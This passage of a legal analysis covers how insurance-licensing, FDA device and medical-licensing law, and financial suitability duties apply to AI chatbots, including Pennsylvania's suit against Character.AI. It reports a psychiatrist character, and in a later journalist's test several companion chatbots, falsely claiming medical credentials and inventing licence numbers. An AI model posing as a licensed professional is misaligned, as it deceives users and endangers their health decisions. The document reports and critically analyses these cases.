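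Insurify then returns quotes from some of its more than 120 partner insurers, and ChatGPT only displays them. Each insurer sets its own prices and applies its own criteria for accepting a driver.

Once a shopper has quotes on screen, she can compare prices, cover and payment schedules and ask questions such as "How much coverage do I need?", one of the examples Insurify suggests. A reply to that question might have been general education before she had any quotes, but now it may well be advice about one of the contracts in front of her. Because Insurify sells insurance, such advice is negotiation, which requires a licence even if she never buys.

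If she picks a quote, she finishes either on the insurer's website or through Insurify's agency, depending on the insurer. *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (Market Realist, 2026), a rather promotional article, found that the details from the chat are already filled in on the insurer's site. Insurify earns a commission only if she buys.

Insurify's licence covers the agency's part, but it is less clear who is responsible if ChatGPT's own model adds a remark about the quotes, for example that one of the insurers is slow to pay claims. The driver would see the remark in the same window as Insurify's material and might reasonably assume it came from her agent.

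AI chatbots still bring in a small share of insurance customers, but that share is growing fast. Insurify says that 5.7% of its new customers in the first half of 2026 found it through conversations with ChatGPT and other AI chatbots, up from 0.15% a year earlier.

### What Liberty Mutual's rating engine solves

Liberty Mutual says its own rating engine, conventional software that applies the insurer's pricing formula to a driver's details, produces the quotes in its app. This removes the most obvious danger, that a language model might make up a plausible price. It also means that two drivers with identical details should get the same price, however ChatGPT words its replies. That matters legally because most states require car insurers to file their rates with the regulator and charge what they filed.

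The engine can only price the details it receives. Recamara (2026), in *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes*, points out that the chat could misinterpret a customer's answers and produce a quote that does not reflect the real risk. Suppose a driver writes that she works from home but takes the car to see clients most Fridays. On a form, she would choose between fixed descriptions of how she uses the car. In a chat, the model has to make that choice based on her sentence, and if it records no business use, the engine calculates a price that leaves out her client visits. After an accident, the insurer might dispute her claim, and she would have to show that the mistake was not hers. Liberty Mutual sends customers to its website to settle their cover before they buy, which gives her a chance to catch the error.

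An accurate quote can also be for the wrong policy. The legal minimum of liability cover is cheap, but it could be a poor choice for a homeowner who could lose the house in a lawsuit. Market Realist found that ChatGPT, without any plugin, would suggest liability limits based on a user's net worth. If a user asks for that kind of help midway through a quote, a language model writes the answer without using the rating engine.

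Labels can steer people too. Agency Checklists (2026) published a screenshot in which Plymouth Rock's app offers a customer three home policies, called Good, Better and Best, at $139, $175 and $218 a month. "Best" seems to mean the most extensive cover, but a customer who has just described her home might read it as a personal recommendation. Plymouth Rock is openly trying to sell her a policy, so the label makes little difference to its licensing position in the US, but it would be a risk for a British firm making non-advised sales.

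Recamara also notes that Liberty Mutual has duties of disclosure, fair treatment and complaint handling, and that regulators have not yet tested how it meets them on a platform it does not control. An earlier version of the insurer's app seems to have disappeared from ChatGPT after a short time.

### When the platform itself might be soliciting

OpenAI has a much smaller role when a user picks an app from the directory than when ChatGPT brings up an insurer unasked. In the first case, OpenAI is like the landlord of a shopping centre that has an insurance agency as a tenant, and hardly anyone would say the landlord is selling insurance.

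Ranking gives the platform more influence. OpenAI said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* that it might feature popular apps more prominently in the directory, or have ChatGPT recommend them. Putting one agency's app above another's does not urge anyone to apply for a particular policy, so in the US it is probably not soliciting. The EU definition is more likely to cover the platform if it ranks the policies themselves, gives users a way to buy them and earns money from doing so.

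OpenAI's advertising policy of July 2026 may allow insurance advertisements in ChatGPT in the US and require advertisers to prove that they hold any necessary licence, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*. The Model Act exempts people who only advertise through mass media and do not intend to solicit in the state. A banner that every user sees fits that exemption fairly well, but an advertisement that the system selects because a user has just mentioned buying a car fits it less well.

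The case for treating the platform as an insurance solicitor is strongest when ChatGPT suggests an insurer the user did not ask about. For example, a parent might ask which child seats fit a certain car and get a reply that ends by proposing a quote from a named insurer. That is very close to asking someone to apply to a particular company, and the case would be stronger if the insurer paid the platform for each sale.

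Even if OpenAI received a fee for each policy sold, it could argue that it does not need a licence. The NAIC's *Activities Requiring Licensure*, a chapter of its handbook for state regulators, describes a trade association that receives a fee from an insurer for every member who buys a policy. The association needs no licence, because it does not sell, solicit or negotiate. So a fee per sale does not by itself make the recipient an agent. But the example assumes that the association does not solicit, and a regulator would argue that a tailored suggestion in a chat is solicitation. If the regulator won, the fee would make OpenAI's position worse, because the Model Act forbids anyone who needed a licence and lacked one from accepting a commission.

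There is also a policy argument against licensing the platform. A licensed agency or insurer is responsible for each of the American apps, so the customer already has somebody to pursue, and a licensing duty might deprive users of help, as it might with investment questions in Britain. This is convincing when the platform only passes on a customer who has chosen a firm, but much less so when the platform chooses the firm, because then no licensed person is responsible for the choice. People do act on AI answers. Bolivar's *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* cites a J.D. Power survey in which 37% of the insurance customers who had used AI to research cover changed their policy because of what it told them.

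AI agents also complicate the definition of negotiating. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American home insurer Kin adopted WebMCP, a technique that lets AI agents use a website's functions directly, so that ChatGPT can get a quote for a homeowner. Getting a quote is not obtaining insurance, but an agent that went on to buy the policy would be obtaining insurance for a buyer, and its advice on the policy's terms could then count as negotiation.

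### What American regulators have said

Neither the NAIC nor any state appears to have issued a rule specifically for insurance sales through chatbots. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, which Bolivar says 23 states and Washington, D.C., have adopted, covers how insurers govern their own systems. The Mississippi Insurance Department addressed its July 2026 bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, to companies that hold the state's certificate of authority, which makers of general-purpose assistants do not. Bolivar adds that regulators have not settled who earns the commission when a customer buys through a chatbot without a human agent.

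The Texas bulletin of June 2026 comes closest to addressing chatbots that sell or advise on insurance. It lists the agent-licensing law among the laws that regulated companies must follow when they use AI, and it extends the state insurance department's expectations to any third party working with them. That could include OpenAI when it offers an insurer's app in ChatGPT, but the bulletin is addressed to regulated entities and their representatives, and OpenAI is not obviously either. The department also invites consumers to complain about the use of AI and says it will investigate. A driver who got a bad quote through an insurer's app could complain about the insurer. If ChatGPT had recommended the policy without an app, the department would first have to decide whether OpenAI had acted as an insurance agent.

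## When a chatbot's health answer counts as medical practice or a medical device

In the United States, a chatbot that discusses symptoms can fall under federal device law and state medical licensing law. If the chatbot is a medical device, its maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it. Under licensing law, a medical board can go to court against anyone who practises medicine, or poses as a doctor, without a licence.

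A chatbot's health answer can count as medical practice without counting as a medical device, and vice versa. For example, a thermometer is a medical device but does not practise medicine, while someone who diagnoses their neighbours may well be practising medicine without using a device. Neither the FDA nor any state medical board appears to have brought a case on either ground against the maker of a general-purpose assistant, although Pennsylvania has sued a company whose chatbots play characters.

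### Intended use

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intent from evidence such as labels, advertising and the product's design. A phone's torch is not a medical device, though many parents use one to look down a child's throat, but the same light would be a device if a company sold it for spotting tonsillitis.

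This test favours the makers of general-purpose assistants, who can argue that they built a tool for writing, coding and conversation and that users chose to ask it about their symptoms. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. But OpenAI weakened its own argument in January 2026, when it opened a health section in ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records. The company said that the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is evidence of intention, but the FDA does not have to accept it if the section's design and marketing suggest otherwise.

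Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. People do use them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, a researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of the people who used language models had used one for mental health. But a test based on what users do rather than what makers intend would also classify search engines and medical encyclopaedias as medical devices.

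### The exemption for clinicians' software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software out of the device definition, including certain programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads this exemption. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
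2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

One of the FDA's examples is a program for doctors who treat kidney failure. It reads a patient's diagnosis and test results, lists treatments from practice guidelines, and shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment. The doctor knows the guidelines, has time to check the match and can reject the list.

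The same program would fail the third and fourth criteria if the hospital gave it to the patient, because a patient is not a health care professional. Few patients could check the program's reasoning anyway. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, such as a program that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal.

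The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. A doctor's training might make them question an odd recommendation, while a patient often has nothing else to go on. Some people with a long illness do know a good deal about it, and a chatbot can explain a guideline in plainer words than the original. But Congress limited the exemption to software for professionals, so a chatbot's maker cannot use it for a product aimed at patients, however well the chatbot explains its recommendations. The FDA could still choose not to enforce the device rules against such products. It proposed this for some of them in drafts of this guidance, then left the proposal out of the final version in 2022.

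### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a small correction on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA had read the third criterion as requiring a list of options. A program could therefore count as a regulated device if it named only the one suitable antibiotic, but might not if it also listed two worse ones.

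The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" and not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency still interprets the statute as classifying such software as a device, so it could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. It has not defined "clinically appropriate". It also still excludes software used for urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot, because the doctor would have too little time to check its answer.

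None of this helps a company that offers a chatbot to patients. Covington notes that the FDA announced no new policy on health chatbots, symptom checkers or other consumer-facing tools. The FDA presented the revision as part of its work on AI, but the guidance mentions AI only as one technique a maker might have to describe to doctors. The agency did not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the four criteria, or how it would treat AI-written prescription renewals, which Utah has since begun testing.

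### What the FDA leaves alone

The FDA may not enforce its device rules against all patient software that counts as a device. It publishes a list of 19 low-risk functions that it does not intend to regulate for now. One uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. Others recommend a type of health care facility based on a user's symptoms, or report known interactions between a patient's drugs.

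According to the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, the agency wants to regulate software that analyses one patient's details and gives a specific output or directive for diagnosis or treatment. It normally doesn't regulate software that coaches someone with diabetes to eat better, provided the software suggests no specific treatment.

The FDA has a separate general wellness policy for low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. It first issued the policy in 2016 and revised it in 2019 and January 2026, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Under the latest revision, the agency will not focus on certain wellness products that measure things like blood glucose, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). That could help the maker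 of an assistant that comments on readings from a watch or sensor. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom gave its over-the-counter products a generative AI feature that makes personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA.

The table classifies four possible chatbot answers. The device column is for a chatbot that its maker offers for health use, since the FDA would otherwise first have to establish that the maker intended that use. The licensing column shows how the same answer would be classified if an unlicensed person gave it to one individual. This column is approximate because each state defines the practice of medicine in its own words.

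| The answer | Device law | Licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep regular hours and avoid caffeine in the evening, and you may sleep better. | General wellness | Ordinary advice that anyone may give |
| A fever and sore throat can come from a cold, flu or strep. See a doctor if you have trouble swallowing. | Probably left alone, like a symptom checklist | Probably general information |
| You have strep throat. Take the amoxicillin left over from last year. | Probably a regulated device, since it diagnoses and treats one patient | Probably the practice of medicine |
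| Take six units of insulin before this meal. | A regulated device, much like the FDA's own example | Probably the practice of medicine, unless it only repeats a doctor's instructions |

The second answer, the list of possible causes, has the least secure legal status of the four. The FDA's list describes software with a fixed checklist, whose developer can write down every possible output and show it to a doctor before launch, but a language model composes a new reply each time. A user who gets the list of causes may well ask which one is most likely and then what to take for it, so the chatbot could be giving the third answer two messages later. The list of causes can itself do harm if it leaves out the dangerous one, although the FDA treats this kind of function as low-risk.

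### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA took up these problems on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. Its central idea is to judge risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts, from offering information to taking action itself, and one for how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

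Several of the questions concern chatbots for patients. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. It also asks about conversations that become more directive as they go on. Tools that advise whether to seek urgent care get particular attention because they can fill emergency rooms by sending everyone with indigestion to hospital, or contribute to a death by reassuring someone who is having a heart attack.

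The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled on how the medical profession assesses clinicians. A developer would first test the software on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Clinical confirmation would follow, perhaps by running it in a working clinic without letting it affect patient care. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

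This would make device law look more like licensing, where new doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can change overnight when the supplier of its underlying model releases an update, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes little in the days after an exam. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes.

The FDA's discussion paper does not resolve whether an ordinary health conversation with a chatbot involves a medical device. Covington calls this a threshold issue for many developers in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA acknowledged only that some or all health uses of generative AI may lie outside its focus. The paper is not a draft rule or guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports that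 more than 500 arrived, with competing views on what the agency should do. Covington estimates that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance took several more years.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them but none that used generative AI, and few companies want to be first. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. The FDA has let some generative AI products into a pilot called TEMPO, whose participants can collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

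### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under licensing law in the state's Commonwealth Court (case 220 MD 2026). Character.AI users chat with characters that other users have created. The site has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters, according to the complaint.

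The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) reports that one of the department's investigators opened a free account from Harrisburg, searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April the site had counted about 45,500 interactions with this character, though many may have come from the same users.

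The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him to see if medication might help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." In later replies, it said it had a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in Britain with a specialty in psychiatry. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and it gave an invalid licence number.

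The state relies on the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so, whether through a title such as physician or otherwise. The state argues that the character did this by using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number, and that the company is responsible because it allowed the character to talk to the public. Under the Act, the state can seek an injunction without showing that anyone was harmed. It has asked the court to order the company to stop. The state's Shapiro Administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case goes on.

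The company responds that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat has prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, part of the argument is that a user who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defence against a patient suing for compensation, but it is weaker here because the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on the character or believed it.

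The fiction argument is stronger if the company applies it to the meaning of "hold forth". An actor who plays a surgeon on television and reads out a licence number has not held himself out as a surgeon, because everybody knows he is acting. The "Emilie" description similarly invites the user into a scene. But a television doctor cannot answer a viewer who asks whether he is licensed in the viewer's state. The investigator described symptoms of depression, a common illness, and someone who actually had it could have typed the same words. The court will have to decide how far a disclaimer on the page keeps the scene fictional when the replies address a real person's health.

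The company might also argue that the user who created "Emilie" is responsible, since federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. However, the user only set up the character. The company's own language model wrote the sentence about Philadelphia and made up the licence number. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* notes that the alleged practitioner is neither a physician nor a human being, so the state has to persuade the court that a company can practise medicine through its software.

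The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if the state wins completely, the effect could be modest, because the allegations centre on posing as a doctor. The company could probably comply by stopping its characters from claiming titles and licences, and the characters could still discuss depression with users who describe it.

### How common the false claims are

After the suit, the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's method on other sites. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that a journalist listed hypothetical symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI each gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked for one.

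The test shows that the behaviour is easy to produce, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. The journalist picked a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, described one. Replika's chatbot at first said it could not give medical advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave the false number only after the journalist told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence under the same circumstances. The false-title theory would therefore rarely apply to the general-purpose assistants that most people use. A state acting against them would have to argue that the advice itself is the practice of medicine, which is harder to prove.

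Pennsylvania has set up a 12-member task force on AI and unlicensed practice, and a form and hotline for complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Kentucky has sued Character.AI on different grounds, alleging that it exposed minors to harm in violation of the state's consumer law.

British law would treat "Emilie" somewhat differently, because the UK has no general offence of practising medicine without a licence. An unregistered person may give health advice if they avoid certain restricted activities. The Medical Act 1983 does make it an offence to wilfully and falsely pretend to be a registered doctor. The claim of British registration fits the "falsely pretend" part well, but a prosecutor would also have to show that somebody at the company made it wilfully. In Britain too, whether a chatbot is a medical device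 depends on the purpose its maker intends.

### Laws against AI doctors and AI therapists

California has addressed the false-title problem in Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, which makes companies that develop or deploy AI subject to the state's existing bans on implying a medical licence. They may not use terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product itself, that suggest a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards can enforce the law. Because the duty rests on the company, the law avoids the argument in Pennsylvania about whether software can hold itself out as anything. It is also separate from the rules that require a notice when AI has written a message, so a company whose chatbot carries such a notice could still break AB 489 if the chatbot signs itself "MD".

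Other states have concentrated on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their laws prohibit rather different things. Nevada's AB 406 mainly forbids companies to claim that an AI system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care, so a company can largely comply by changing its claims. Illinois's HB 1806 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A licensed therapist there may use AI for scheduling and notes but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would.

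The Illinois law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. OpenAI would presumably claim that exemption when a user asks ChatGPT how to get through a divorce, but the exemption seems a poor fit for a long run of nightly conversations with someone who is depressed. Limbic's place in the FDA pilot does not settle its legal position in Illinois, because an exemption from federal device rules is not a licence to provide therapy.

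A New York bill, S7263, would go furthest. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, in medicine and several other professions. Dechert reports that the state senate passed an amended version, S7263A, on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. The amended bill would let the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day, but it no longer allows injured users to sue. Operators could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. If the bill became law, the company's defence in Pennsylvania would help very little in New York, and the law could apply to general-purpose assistants even if they never claimed to be doctors.

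Supporters of these laws argue that the state examines therapists and removes the bad ones, so a company should not be able to avoid the exam by using software. The main objection, as with advice about money, is that some users have no professional to turn to instead. A law against false titles does not harm these users, but a law against the conversations might. Whether such a law protects more people than it leaves without help depends on how good the chatbots are, which the FDA has only begun to work out how to test.

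### Private suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Patients can sue without waiting for a regulator. In 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often together with spiritual guidance. He also alleges that he delayed getting care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs.

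A claim like this does not depend on the FDA or a medical board. The plaintiff has to show that the company did something wrong, that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor earlier, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury. Accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence could help him show the first. If the law required a licence, the company broke the law each time its chatbot gave a diagnosis, however careful its engineers had been.

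Courts have not always accepted this shortcut. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman was paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show he had treated her badly, and that she had to prove he lacked the skill and care of a competent practitioner. New York later changed the rule by statute, and California lets courts increase the damages when someone injures a person while working without a required licence. For a plaintiff suing OpenAI, the harder task is still to persuade a court that ChatGPT's reply was the practice of medicine. OpenAI can point to its usage policies, which in October 2025 ruled out tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. A plaintiff would answer that ChatGPT gives such advice to anyone who asks, and that a company cannot blame its users for taking what its product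 offers.

### The free-speech objection

Medical advice is mostly words, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to decide who may speak. One objection to licensing is therefore that if a state cannot license the author of a book on chest pain, it cannot license a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain.

Recent cases have strengthened the objection. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, though it allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. In *Hines v. Pardo* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a retired Texas veterinarian who had advised pet owners by email without first examining the animals, although state law required an examination. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for a Colorado counsellor who challenged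 the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. It held that applying the ban to her counselling, which consisted only of talk, discriminated by viewpoint and called for rigorous scrutiny.

Defenders of licensing now have a strong precedent too. In August 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult patients there by telemedicine. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the judges saw the requirement as part of a long history of state control over medicine, and held that it did not have to pass the strictest First Amendment test. A video consultation is almost entirely talk, so the decision weakens the argument that advice escapes licensing because it is speech. The decision is consistent with *Chiles* because New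 Jersey's rule depends on who is consulting the patient, not on the opinion they express.

The ruling helps Pennsylvania but does not decide its case. A federal appeals court's view of the First Amendment does not bind a state court, though the state court will probably take it seriously. The New Jersey doctors also wanted to treat particular patients. Three justices in *Lowe v. SEC* accepted licensing for that kind of individual service because the adviser takes charge of one client's affairs. A chatbot's private reply about one person's symptoms is more like that consultation than like a book, even though nobody at the company knows the patient exists.

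Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who had killed himself, that the output was protected speech. The judge did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The users' right may prove more useful to chatbot makers, because users are people who want to read the answers.

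The strength of the objection therefore depends on the law. It is weakest against AB 489 and similar statutes, because the Constitution gives little protection to a company that misleads customers about a licence. Pennsylvania's claim is almost as safe, but the company insists that "Emilie" is fiction, which the Constitution protects. The Illinois law regulates a service that has long been licensed, but the service is conversation, so after *Chiles* a court might look at the law closely. New York's bill is the most vulnerable to the objection. To apply it to a general-purpose assistant, the state would have to explain why it is unlawful for a chatbot to answer a question with a sentence that anyone may print in a medical encyclopaedia.

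## Whether the advice suits the person: suitability duties

A firm with the right licence may let a chatbot advise its customers, but the advice must still suit each customer. Suppose a woman has $20,000 in a bank savings account and owes $8,000 at 22% interest on a credit card from the same bank. She tells the assistant in the bank's app about the $20,000 and asks what to invest it in. The assistant asks her age, when she will need the money and how much risk she is willing to take, then recommends a cheap, diversified index fund.

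Every sentence of that answer could be true and the fund could be excellent, but the assistant never asked about debt. If the fund earns 6% over the next year and she keeps the card balance, she gains $1,200 and pays $1,760 in interest, a net loss of $560. If she repaid the $8,000 balance and invested the remaining $12,000, she would gain $720, which is $1,280 better. The saving from repaying the card is also certain, whereas the fund could fall.

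An assistant that told everyone to repay debt first would also sometimes be wrong. One customer's employer might match pension contributions dollar for dollar, which beats saving 22% interest on a card, and another customer's card might charge no interest until next summer. The assistant has to find out about such circumstances before it gives advice.

### The standards in each sector

| Standard | When it applies | What it requires |
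| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation Best Interest (US brokers) | A broker recommends a security, or a strategy involving securities, to a retail customer | Act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation |
| Fiduciary duty (US investment advisers) | Throughout the advisory relationship | Care and loyalty, including monitoring where the adviser has taken that on |
| Suitability assessment (UK and EU investment firms) | A firm makes a personal recommendation or manages a portfolio | Learn the client's knowledge, finances and objectives, and recommend only what fits them |
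| Consumer Duty (UK financial firms) | A firm deals with retail customers, with or without advice | Act to deliver good outcomes and avoid causing foreseeable harm |
| NAIC annuity rule (most US states) | An agent or insurer recommends an annuity | Act in the consumer's best interest, on the basis of a profile that includes debts |
| Demands and needs (UK and EU insurance) | Before an insurance sale | Propose only policies consistent with what the customer wants and needs |
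| Standard of care (medicine) | A clinician treats or advises a patient | Use the skill and care of a competent practitioner |

The two American investment standards differ mainly in how long they last, and SEC staff think they generally lead to substantially similar results. Neither covers everything a bank sells. If the assistant had put the woman's savings into a certificate of deposit (a fixed-term bank deposit), the bank would have owed her no best-interest duty, though federal law would still have forbidden it from deceiving her.

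British and EU firms follow versions of the same law, MiFID II, which defines a client's financial situation to include regular financial commitments, such as payments on a card. A firm that does not obtain the information it needs must not make a recommendation. The annuity rule also explicitly covers debt, but it creates no fiduciary relationship and does not extend to life or home insurance. The demands-and-needs test is less strict. A travel policy that excludes heart conditions fails the test if the customer has asked for cover for her angina, but a policy can pass without being the best on the market.

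The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to monitor what happens to their customers. If a British bank's assistant only explained index funds and linked to one, it would have made no personal recommendation, so the bank would owe no suitability assessment. Under the Duty, the bank should still notice if many of the people who follow the link are carrying expensive debt. The Duty requires only what a prudent firm could reasonably do, so it does not guarantee good results. Customers cannot sue under it, but they can complain to the Ombudsman. Mills calls the FCA's outcomes-based approach the right basis for AI. He helped to build the Duty, so he is not disinterested, but his view is reasonable because a firm can measure outcomes however its chatbot words its answers. The weakness is that the outcome of pension advice may take twenty years to appear.

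In medicine, courts compare a doctor's conduct with competent practice. English courts have held since *Bolam* (1957) that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and since *Bolitho* (1997) that the opinion must also have a logical basis. A man with a sore back might ask which painkiller to take without mentioning that he takes a blood thinner. Ibuprofen is generally a reasonable suggestion but would be dangerous for him, and a competent pharmacist would ask what other medicines he takes before suggesting it. He could normally sue only if the advice injured him, whereas a financial regulator can penalise unsuitable advice even if nobody lost money.

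### Finding out about the customer

All of these standards depend on facts about the customer. eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the US government's online text of the rule, defines a customer's profile by items such as age, other investments, tax status, time horizon and risk tolerance. The rule does not name debt, although "financial situation and needs" plainly covers it. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, which gives staff views from April 2023 and does not have the force of a rule, names "assets and debts". A bank could hardly claim not to know about a balance on its own card. Its brokerage arm may be a separate company that cannot see the card account, but the assistant can always ask the customer.

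Language models are well suited to interviewing people. They can explain unfamiliar terms, follow up vague replies and take in facts that a standard form has no place for. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, in which volunteers played three imaginary investors, based on written descriptions, in conversation with an assistant. Sixty participants supplied usable data. On average, the assistant captured 70% of the investor's preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert. It nearly matched the expert on two of the investors, but on the third, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, it scored 53% and the expert 89%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the assistant sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed, especially after contradictory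 replies. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small even at the time, so the study is better evidence of the ways such interviews fail than of the current failure rate.

Participants then discussed four shares with the assistant and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Participants scored 0.11 with an assistant that had no information about their investor. With a personalised assistant, they scored 0.48 if the interview had gone well and −0.23 if it had gone badly. Yet they rated the personalised and non-personalised assistants much the same on nearly every question, including whether the adviser understood their needs.

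General-purpose assistants often do not interview the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about money and health, with another model scoring the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the scoring model gave the answers an average of about 5 (safe). Given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and little support, it scored the same answers at about 3 (somewhat unsafe). Adding up to five personal facts to the question raised the score only to almost 4. The researchers did not check the scoring model against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

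Few customers can be relied on to mention everything that matters, so a bank can have the chatbot complete a standard form during the conversation. The language model asks the questions in its own words and fills in the form, the customer confirms the entries, and conventional software blocks any recommendation until the entries for debt, income and emergency savings are complete. SEC staff similarly expect human advisers to generally decline to make recommendations until they have enough information. A reviewer could also search the transcripts afterwards for recommendations made without an earlier question about debt.

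### Knowing the product and its alternatives

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation and have reason to believe that it could suit at least some customers. According to the SEC staff, an individual broker cannot meet this duty by relying on the firm's approved list. So if an AI assistant makes the recommendations, someone at the firm has to understand the products and control what the assistant tells people about them.

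A model given a firm's fund documents can condense forty pages into a short explanation at whatever level the customer wants. It may also misstate a charge or describe last year's version of a fund. These errors are the easiest to catch, because software can check every figure in the transcripts against the official documents.

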